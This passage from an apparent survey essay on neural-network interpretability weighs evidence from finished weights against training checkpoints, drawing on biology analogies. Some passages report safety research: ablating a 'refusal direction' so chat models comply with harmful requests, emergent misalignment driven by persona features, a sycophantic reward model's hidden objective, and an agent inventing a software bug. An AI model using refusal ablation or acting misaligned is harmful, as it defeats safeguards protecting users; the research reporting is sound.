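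Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.3 on everything else has an index of 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs has an index of 1.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) notes that researchers often used the selectivity of neurons to explain what a network is "doing". A neuron that responds mainly to dogs, for example, can look like a unit of understanding. Ablation had already cast doubt on this explanation. Morcos and others had found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons generalised no better, and sometimes worse. But ablation studies also disagreed. One found that selectivity looked useful when researchers removed many neurons together. In another, removing a selective neuron lowered accuracy on some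 categories, not always the one it responded to most, and raised it on others.

Leavitt and Morcos blamed the method, since ablation can overlook neurons that duplicate each other and cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons at all. They changed the training instead (level E), by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

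where $\overline{SI}$ is the average index across the network. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, a mild penalty ($\alpha = -1$) cut the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty cut the index to 0.12 and left accuracy about where it had started. Every reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and a strong one lowered it to about 25 per cent.

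The penalty also reduced selectivity in the most selective combinations of neurons that Leavitt and Morcos could find. This is evidence against the possibility that selectivity had only spread from single neurons to combinations of them. Selectivity can still be useful. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a follow-up study in which enforcing it could make networks harder to fool with deliberately altered images, while impeding it made them handle natural changes better.

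So networks learn more selectivity than they need for accuracy. Researchers had made this correction through ablation and retraining, without examining any checkpoints, but it didn't explain why the selective neurons exist.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked neurons' selectivity for particular image categories during training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch, fell over the next few, then settled at a lower level. It stayed high in the last layers, which have to produce the category.

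They also ablated the selective neurons at different epochs. In most of the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, while removing neurons at random did roughly the same damage throughout. Random removal was still more harmful at every epoch, so selective neurons were never the most important ones in those layers.

The best evidence comes from penalising selectivity during different parts of training. Ranadive and colleagues set $\alpha$ to −20, a much stronger penalty than the one that had improved ResNet18, and applied it only to the early and middle layers.

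| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start onwards | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Close to normal |
| During the first four epochs only | Lower at first, normal by about epoch 20 |

Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestigial, left over from a time when they were useful. They speculated that a network that has barely begun to learn behaves almost like a single layer, so its later layers can rely directly on crude category detectors in the earlier ones. They supported this with the finding that early and late layers represent images much more similarly at the start of training than afterwards.

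This seems to contradict the finding that networks do better with less selectivity, but the penalties differed in strength. Ranadive and colleagues also tried $\alpha = -1$, and applying it from the start had about the same effect as applying it later. A network apparently needs some selectivity in its first epoch, but less than it would normally learn.

A penalty of −20 is also large enough that it may disrupt a new network for reasons that have little to do with selective neurons. A classifier that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 categories has a loss of about 6.9, and an average selectivity index of 0.3 would add another 6. Ranadive and colleagues found that increasing selectivity in the first epochs was harmful as well, and that pressure in either direction made the network predict a few categories too often. The same penalty did almost no harm one epoch later, so the first epoch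 is special, but possibly only because the network is generally fragile then. The recovery by epoch 20 also suggests that suppressing selectivity briefly delays learning without permanently damaging it.

The word "vestigial" slightly overstates what the measurements show. Ranadive and colleagues tracked average selectivity in each group of layers, not in individual neurons. To show that a selective neuron in the finished network is a remnant, they would have to establish that the same neuron was selective in the first epoch, when selectivity was useful. In two smaller classifiers, the earliest layers had no initial peak in selectivity, although suppressing it from the start still hurt performance.

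Even so, this is the best evidence in the field for a vestigial structure, which Saphra's essay in The Gradient had treated mainly as a possibility. More work on the final weights could have confirmed that the early and middle layers hardly rely on selective neurons, but showing that those neurons had mattered more in the first epoch required measurements from that epoch.

### Attention that follows grammar

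BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides of the gap. If a bird "builds ugly ___", the words "builds" and "ugly" are useful clues because they have a direct grammatical link to the missing word, "nests". Researchers who examined finished BERT-style models found attention heads that specialise in such links. One head might attend from nouns to their adjectives and another from verbs to their objects. Pruning heads like these also did more damage than pruning others, so it was natural to conclude that the model uses them to handle grammar.

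In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues did not think this evidence was enough, for the reasons Saphra had already given against relying on ablation. They also compared 25 finished copies of BERT trained with different random seeds. The copies whose attention followed grammar more closely were no better at grammar or at filling in words. On that evidence, an investigator might reasonably have dismissed the heads as a side effect of training.

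Chen and colleagues then trained their own copies, measuring both the internal structure and the ability during training. For the structure, they checked on 1,000 newspaper articles how often the word a specialised head attended to most was the correct grammatical partner. For the ability, they used BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

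Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss fell steeply. Grammatical attention appeared abruptly at the beginning of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP scores jumped shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. The order was the same in all three runs. Five of the 25 released copies came with checkpoints, but these were too far apart to show the two jumps separately.

The order fits the idea that grammar depends on the heads, but a common cause could produce it too. To test the dependence, Chen and colleagues changed the loss (level E):

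$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight from one word to the other in any head. A positive $\lambda$ discourages grammatical attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. The last column is the score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, after fine-tuning.

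| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With grammatical attention suppressed, the models' grammar never improved suddenly. Chen and colleagues concluded that the attention pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is too strong if it means a model cannot learn grammar any other way. The suppressed models still scored 0.67, losing a little under a third of the normal model's advantage over guessing. With three runs of each version, the difference in scores is only about twice its standard error. Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost.

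The penalty may also have removed more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general. Saphra's essay had raised a similar doubt about finished models, which might link the two words of "football match" because they often occur together and not because of syntax. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could have affected something closely tied to grammatical attention. But when they changed the point in training at which this attention appeared, the jump in grammatical ability moved with it and always came afterwards, which supports their account.

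Encouraging the pattern did not improve grammar and made the model worse at everything else. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of grammatical attention and gains nothing from more. If all 25 finished copies had passed that threshold, this would also explain why they showed no correlation.

Suppressing the pattern briefly and then allowing it gave a slightly better model than normal training did (last row of the table). Nobody had proposed this from studying the finished model. Chen and colleagues think that grammatical attention competes with another strategy, which draws on more distant words and appears at around step 6,000 when they suppress grammatical attention. Models did worst if the suppression ended while they were acquiring this other strategy, and after longer suppression the spike in grammatical attention never came. The benefit of brief suppression stopped being significant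 in longer runs, so it may only be an early advantage.

In this case, the training history supported the original reading. Pruning finished models had identified the right heads, although comparisons between finished models had suggested otherwise. An investigator with only the final weights could have strengthened the pruning evidence, for example by patching attention between sentences with different grammar. That would have shown what the heads do now, but not whether the model needed them to learn grammar or that they had displaced a competitor.

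### Two destinations or one slow road

Saphra's own example, the text classifiers that fell into clusters, needed checkpoints for a narrower purpose. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT. For each task, the classifiers differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, which set the order of the examples and the final layer's starting weights.

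In one task, classifiers had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", while "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. The classifiers did similarly well on ordinary test sentences, but some had learned to answer yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. This shortcut showed up on a special test set of pairs that shared the same words but where one sentence did not follow from the other.

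Juneja and colleagues wanted to know whether the two kinds of classifier also sit in different regions of weight space. They took pairs of finished models, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and mixed their weights in every proportion. If the mixtures have a higher loss than the originals, a barrier lies between the two models. Its height is

$$\text{BH}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \big(\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

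with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3 high. Juneja and colleagues used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line as a distance between models, and grouped the models by it. Two clusters emerged. Models in the smaller one mostly relied on shared words, while those in the larger one took account of sentence structure. A model's cluster predicted its score on the special test much better than the sharpness of its minimum did, which was a popular explanation at the time. The researchers found similar clusters on a second task, which was to spot duplicate questions.

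All of this work used only finished models, though many of them. It did not rule out Saphra's worry that the shortcut models were simply slow to learn.

A loss barrier between two finished models cannot show that training was unable to get from one to the other. The barrier lies on the straight line between them, and training does not have to follow a straight line. Earlier researchers had found that curved paths of constant low loss generally connect trained networks.

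The deciding evidence was a set of checkpoints (level D) from the duplicate-question classifiers. Only the shortcut models near the edge of their cluster drifted towards the better cluster. If the shortcut models had simply been training slowly, those at the centre should have been drifting that way too. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the clusters can trap a training run, and that it may be possible to tell from an early checkpoint which strategy a model will end up using.

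This conclusion holds for the length of training they used. The modular-addition networks in the grokking experiments looked settled for thousands of steps before they generalised, so a run that appears trapped might still escape much later. Juneja and colleagues also report movement between clusters only for the duplicate-question task.

Here an investigator without checkpoints could instead have resumed fine-tuning from the finished shortcut models and watched where they went. That requires the training data and the means to train (levels C and E), but no record of the earlier training. It might even be a better test, because it covers the period after the original run stopped. She could also have examined the finished models' internal mechanisms, since Biderman and colleagues cite later research that connects such clusters to different mechanisms. But mechanisms that differ at the end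 of training could still converge later, so finding them would not by itself rule out the slow road.

### In-context learning that disappears

A structure can also vanish before anyone examines the model. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that models often lose in-context learning as training continues. Earlier research on how the ability arises had mostly assumed that models keep it once they have it.

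"The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers" describes models trained on artificial data, where a model could get the right answer either by working it out from examples in the prompt or by memorising it during training (in-weights learning). The models first learned to use the prompt, then gradually stopped and relied on memorised answers instead. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

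The loss kept falling the whole time, so the loss curve did not show that the model had lost an ability. To see the change, researchers have to test for in-context learning at several checkpoints, for instance with prompts where the two strategies give different answers.

Someone who had only the finished model could correctly report that it shows little or no in-context learning. They would be wrong to infer that this architecture, trained on this data, never develops in-context learning. No amount of further work on the final weights would reliably correct that mistake, because a model that lost the ability could look the same as one that never had it. A trace might survive, as in the function-vector heads that started out as induction heads, but an investigator would have to know what to look for.

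The practical consequences are less clear. Developers often train small models for much longer than they need to, because a small model that has seen more text is cheaper to run than a large one of the same quality. Singh and colleagues point out that this extra training could weaken in-context learning. But real text constantly includes names and facts that a model could not have memorised, which should keep in-context learning useful. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues followed, in-context learning scores stayed roughly constant after the early jump.

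It is also unclear how completely one strategy replaces the other. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites a later paper, *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning*. Its title attributes the rise and fall of in-context learning to "coopetition", a blend of cooperation and competition. Two strategies could cooperate if they shared some components. Ablating those components in the finished network would then show that memorised answers depend on them, but an investigator would have no reason to suspect that they had once served in-context learning too.

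## What access the landmark results used

Researchers who train their own small network have its data, its checkpoints and the ability to retrain it, even when their argument uses only the final weights. The access levels given here are therefore the lowest at which the main evidence for each result would still exist. Sample inputs count as training data only if the argument depends on the model having learned from them.

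### Curves, board games and facts

Barez and colleagues trace modern mechanistic interpretability to a group of studies of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The first, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), argued that people can understand a network's neurons, and even its individual weights. Its best example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. The weights between an early, cruder curve detector and a later one form a five-by-five grid. If the two prefer similar orientations, the positive weights trace a curve, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up along an arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron.

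*Curve Detectors* examines one of these neurons in detail. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron, and his labels separated cleanly by activation. Simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built their own curve detectors, setting the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had found. These neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did. Olah writes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the rebuilt circuit had hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small Python program filled in its weights. This is a harder test than ablation because the researchers had to supply every weight themselves. They used photographs from InceptionV1's training set, but only as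 sample images, so the result needs only level A access.

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 left gaps in the range of orientations they detected. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders, used to study the same finished weights, found additional curve detectors in those gaps. Researchers had missed them by looking at single neurons.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without any picture of the board. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. When they changed the activations so that the probes read a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. Linear probes had worked poorly, so the representation seemed to be nonlinear, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023)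 found that linear probes work well if they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Both studies read and edited the board representation with level A access.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and added noise to the encoding of "Space Needle" until it failed. Then they restored the original activations a few at a time. Across about 1,000 facts, the middle MLPs stood out at the last token of the subject. The researchers also introduced a way to edit a fact, called ROME, which changes one of these MLPs:

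$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $W$ is the MLP's output matrix, $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation for the subject, and $v_*$ is an output that produces the new fact. $C$, estimated from ordinary text, helps limit the effect on other subjects. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

The edits worked, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the tracing results hardly predicted which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore does not confirm that the model had stored the fact there. This study also required only level A access.

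Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in 13 open chat models. They subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gave a single direction $r$. With $r$ scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation $h$:

$$h' = h - r\,r^\top h$$

Without this direction, the models mostly complied with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In an appendix, the researchers compared chat models with their base versions (level B) and found that the direction already separated harmful from harmless requests before fine-tuning. They suggested that fine-tuning had repurposed it.

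### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a more ambitious result about finished models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many specialised brain processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

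They measured how a small change to an activation would affect the model's later outputs, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's own output weights gives a list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later.

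When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider". Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts. These word directions account for only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the model's representation of a typical concept, but they affect what it reports far more than the rest of the representation does. Swapping the part along these directions put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest was swapped.

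Some of Sonnet's behavior doesn't depend on the workspace. After a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, Sonnet then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

All of these experiments used level A access. Gurnee and colleagues also compared a finished assistant with its base model (level B). When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the assistant's list contained "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user had finished the message, while the base model's list contained "pain" and "now". The base model has a workspace too, so the workspace cannot come only from fine-tuning. The researchers do not know when in pretraining it appears, or whether it appears gradually.

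### Results that needed more than the final weights

Olah and colleagues had noticed that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer and then spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This was an early example of superposition, and they guessed that it saves neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* with networks small enough to draw. One of them had to squeeze five features into two numbers and recover them:

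$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon would be visible in a single finished network, but the researchers had to train other networks on different data (level E) to learn that it forms because the features are rarely present.

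AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to find human chess concepts in its activations at many checkpoints (level D), and plotted when and in which layers each concept became readable. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, also compared games played by successive versions and saw a crude sense of piece value develop before a good understanding of king safety. Probing only the finished system would have revealed which concepts it represents, but not the order in which they appeared. The probes find only correlations, so they cannot show that AlphaZero uses the concepts when it chooses a move.

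Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes become harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied the same sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on correct or incorrect advice, then ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. Several of the top features resemble characters, including a "toxic persona". Steering against such features suppressed the misalignment.

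Finding the features requires level B access, and comparing correct with incorrect advice is a small level-E experiment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same kind of control, comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain. This cancels out features that only reflect the domain, such as medical vocabulary.

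### Twenty results compared

Below level A, an investigator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The last column shows what would be lost with one level less access.

| Result | Year | Main claim | Level | Lost one level lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve circuits in InceptionV1 | 2020–21 | Neurons detect curves by an algorithm readable in the weights | A | The algorithm |
| Chess concepts in AlphaZero | 2021 | Human concepts become readable at different times | D | Their order and timing |
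| Indirect-object circuit | 2022 | 26 heads find the right name | A | The heads and their roles |
| Factual recall and ROME | 2022 | Middle MLPs help recall facts | A | The location and the edit |
| Toy models of superposition | 2022 | Rare features lead to superposition | E | The effect of rarity |
| Othello-GPT | 2022 | A move predictor tracks the board | A | The internal board |
| Induction heads | 2022 | In small models, they drive the early jump in in-context learning | E | All but the timing |
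| Clusters of BERT classifiers | 2022 | Shortcut learners are trapped, not slow | D | The evidence against slowness |
| Modular addition | 2023 | A network adds with waves, and builds this method before it generalises | A, then D | The algorithm (A); the gradual build-up (D) |
| Class-selective neurons | 2023 | Early training needs them more than later training does | E | The test of that need |
| Grammatical attention in BERT | 2023 | Much of the model's grammar depends on it | E | All but the order of events |
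| Transient in-context learning | 2023 | Models can gain this ability and lose it | D | Any sign that they once had it |
| Features in Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | Activations split into readable features | A | The features |
| Refusal direction | 2024 | One direction controls refusal | A | The direction |
| Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2025 | The model chooses some rhymes in advance | A | The plan |
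| Function-vector heads | 2025 | Many start as induction heads | D | The change of role |
| Features during pretraining | 2025 | Many lasting features start to form around step 1,000 | D | Their dates |
| Persona features | 2025 | They drive emergent misalignment | B | Which features fine-tuning strengthened |
| Audits of a reward-model sycophant | 2025–26 | Agents can find its hidden objective | C, later A | The data search (C); the activation readings (A) |
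| Global workspace in Claude | 2026 | A small set of word-like representations supports report and reasoning | A | The workspace |

Eight of the twenty results are only about what a finished model computes, and they needed only level A. Nine are about how something formed, changed or disappeared, and they all needed level D or E. This pattern is partly true by definition, because any claim about when a structure formed needs at least two copies of the model from different points in training. The division between D and E is more informative. The five results at level D establish when or in what order things happened, while the four at level E test what they depended on.

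Explaining why a structure forms does not always require checkpoints. In the toy models, comparing the finished networks from many training runs was enough. Level E therefore takes little compute for very small networks but a nearly prohibitive amount for large ones.

Changing a model's training can also help establish what the finished model computes. Li and colleagues trained another Othello-GPT without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted legal moves in those games, which it could not have memorised. Gurnee and colleagues also used training to test whether Claude reasons with representations of things it might say. If it does, teaching it what to say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. They fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 on ethical reflections that followed interrupted tasks. On a test in which an agent had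 invented a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 without any prompt to reflect. Ablating the word directions that training had strengthened raised the score to 0.22. This experiment supports a level-A claim with level-E evidence.

Some claims about origins also rest on level B alone. The base-model comparisons for refusal and for the workspace are sound within their limits: fine-tuning cannot have created something that was already present before it, but the comparisons do not cover any of pretraining.

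Persona features are the hardest case. Steering the fine-tuned model shows that these features affect its behaviour now, but not that fine-tuning causes misalignment by strengthening them. Experiments that test whether it does so do not all agree. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes other researchers' attempts to interfere with a persona direction during fine-tuning. In one run, which trained only a small set of added weights, removing the direction throughout cut broad misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4. In another experiment, which trained all the weights, steering the model away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent. Training may have compensated for the steering, leaving the model more misaligned when the steering stopped. Nobody could have predicted both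 results from steering the finished model.

### Why the table cannot rank the approaches

Studies of finished models outnumber studies of training histories partly because public checkpoints are scarce, so outsiders have had little chance to produce landmark results at level D. The table therefore doesn't show which approach is better. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can in principle record every weight, activation and gradient during training, so the scarcity is not a limit of the technology.

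Landmark results are also successes by definition. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with much better coverage in the early layers, where the curve detectors are. Someone who knew only the curve detectors would greatly overestimate how much of the network anyone could explain. The studies of training are selective too, mostly covering small models and cases where the training history revealed something. Nobody has counted the checkpoint studies that found nothing new.

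A higher access level does not mean stronger evidence. The hand-built curve detectors, at level A, are a much more demanding test than the AlphaZero probes, at level D. Olah listed how features and circuits evolve during training among the open questions, on the same slides that presented the rebuilt circuit.

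## Physiology and developmental biology as models for the study of networks

People who study finished networks and people who study training both take a branch of biology as their model. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues drew on neuroscience and cell biology, and compared the close study of a network's neurons to the discovery of cells under the microscope. Saphra prefers evolutionary biology. She adapted the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, telling Quanta Magazine, "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent."

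These approaches coexist in biology. A physiologist explains how a heart works now, a developmental biologist explains how it formed in the embryo, and an evolutionary biologist explains why the animal's lineage has that kind of heart.

### Four questions about one component

In 1961 the zoologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler had left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had prepared the bird to migrate, and a cold air mass arrived that day. Mayr called these the proximate causes. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and that the species had evolved to leave in time. He thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments if they had noticed that one side meant proximate causes and the other meant ultimate ones.

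Two years later Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, expanded the distinction into four questions, about mechanism, development, adaptive significance and evolutionary history. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) classes the first two as proximate and the last two as evolutionary. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan et al., 2019) adapts the questions to machines. They also apply to a single component, such as an induction head.

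| Question | In an animal | In an induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How does the trait work? | It finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies what came next |
| Development | How did it form in this individual? | Recording, matching and copying improved together, so the head appeared suddenly |
| Adaptive significance | How has it affected survival and reproduction? | It lowered the loss on text that repeats itself |
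| Evolutionary history | What did the ancestors have? | Nothing, if training began from random weights; a fine-tuned model inherits the head from its base model |

Researchers can answer the question about mechanism from the final weights (level A), but they usually answer the question about development with checkpoints or new training runs (levels D and E). According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on human evolution, Tinbergen's main point was that the answers to his four questions do not compete, and many disagreements end once people see that they were asking different questions about the same trait.

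The scheme is awkward for Saphra's comparison. *Four principles of bio-musicology*, which applies it to music, assigns mechanism to physiology and development to developmental biology, and counts both as proximate. A study of checkpoints would then be grouped with physiology rather than with evolution. Biologists disagree about how useful the division is. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a review written fifty years after Mayr's paper, reports that his account is still widely accepted but has had both good and bad effects, and lists the relation between evolution and development among the current debates.

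### The circulation of the blood and the laryngeal nerve

William Harvey published his case that blood circulates in 1628, more than two centuries before *On the Origin of Species*. Most physicians then believed that the liver made new blood from food and that the body used it up. Harvey calculated that if the heart pumps half an ounce per beat and beats a thousand times in half an hour, it moves 500 ounces. That is far more than the body contains, and nobody could eat enough to replace it, so the same blood must keep coming back. He also tied bandages around people's arms to block the veins but not the deeper arteries, and the veins swelled on the side nearer the hand.

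Harvey measured, intervened and argued against the main alternative, as a good researcher does when studying a finished model. He never saw the capillaries that connect arteries to veins, but he correctly inferred that some connection existed. Darwin's theory later helped explain why animals have hearts, without changing Harvey's account of what hearts do.

Saphra accepts this kind of case. Her essay in The Gradient lists purposes that were obvious "even to ancient humans": eyes see, hearts pump blood, "and brains are refrigerators". The refrigerator line is a joke about Aristotle, who thought the brain cooled the blood. In the second century, the physician Galen corrected this mistake without the theory of evolution, by showing in experiments on living animals that the brain controls movement and the voice. In his most famous experiment, he cut the nerves to the larynx of a squealing pig,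 which fell silent but kept struggling.

Those nerves, the recurrent laryngeal nerves, also show what physiology leaves out. The left one runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the aorta, and comes back up the neck to the larynx, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. Galen's ablation showed what the nerve does, but nothing about the larynx explains the route. In the fish-like ancestors of mammals, the corresponding nerve ran directly to the gills, behind an artery. As necks lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve with it. Every human embryo repeats part of this process when the nerve hooks under the artery before the heart descends.

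People who develop without the detour show that it is unnecessary. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the artery that normally holds down the right-hand nerve forms differently, and the nerve runs almost straight to the larynx. These people can speak normally. Cutting the nerve could not have shown that the detour is unnecessary, because it destroys the useful connection as well. Ablating an attention head has the same limitation when the head does something useful in an unnecessarily complicated way.

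Saphra's best-known example, the cuckoo, is less convincing. She writes that Europeans believed for centuries that a nesting bird was honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick, until Darwin's work showed that the host was being tricked. But Edward Jenner had already reported in 1788 that the newly hatched cuckoo pushes the host's young out of the nest. Watching living birds was enough to show the harm, although evolution was needed to explain why a bird would go on feeding the chick that had killed her brood.

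The human tailbone has lost its original role as the base of a tail, but muscles that support the pelvic organs still attach to it, so a vestigial part can be useful. A part with no present use is also not necessarily vestigial, since it may never have had a use. Calling a structure in a network vestigial therefore requires evidence about its past as well as its present.

Another part of the heart is a closer analogy to training, because it changes within one lifetime. The wall between the upper chambers of an adult heart has a shallow dent. Before birth, the dent was an opening that let blood bypass the lungs, which did not yet take in air. Someone who dissected only adult hearts could find that the dent has no function, but would have to examine a foetus to learn that it once had one. If Ranadive and colleagues are right about class-selective neurons, those neurons also had a function earlier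 in training that they later lost.

### Two meanings of "function"

Mayr called the study of proximate mechanisms "functional biology". Nesse thinks this caused confusion, because many biologists use "function" to mean a trait's survival advantage, which is an evolutionary matter. Philosophers have distinguished the two meanings more carefully.

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some ability of the system that contains it. On this account, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body delivers oxygen, and how the heart came to exist is irrelevant. Larry Wright had proposed a historical definition in 1973, under which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later developed historical accounts based on selection. On their view, roughly, the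 heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helped animals survive and pass hearts on.

Pumping is a function of the heart on all of these definitions, but they differ on whether its thumping is one too. On the historical accounts it is not, because no animal has a heart for the sake of the noise. On Cummins's account, it depends on which ability an investigator wants to explain. The historical accounts also handle failure more easily, since on them a heart too diseased to pump still has pumping as its function.

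Ablation and patching measure function in Cummins's sense. Researchers then tend to describe the result in historical language, saying what a head is "for". This can produce a dispute, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which contribute little in the intact model but a lot once someone removes the main name movers. Both observations describe present abilities, and anyone with the final weights can test them.

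To call these heads "backups" in Wright's sense is also to claim that they exist because they compensate for failures. This could be true if dropout, or the "natural dropout" that McGrath and colleagues proposed, disabled the main heads during training. A head that filled the gap would then lower the loss, so gradient descent would strengthen it. Two researchers could therefore agree on the result of every ablation and still disagree about whether the heads are backups in this sense.

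The historical meaning of "function" is harder to apply when a component's role changes during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that some function-vector heads had started as induction heads. These heads may have formed because of their original contribution but persisted because of a later one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that functions depend on recent selection, which would make the later contribution the relevant one. A researcher using this definition would need late training checkpoints more than early ones.

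*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that humans explicitly define the training objective, whereas biologists have to infer the pressures that shaped an animal. This gives AI researchers an advantage, but only in explaining the network as a whole. They can know that a model learned to predict the next token without knowing which part of that task a particular attention head helped with.

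### The limits of complete access

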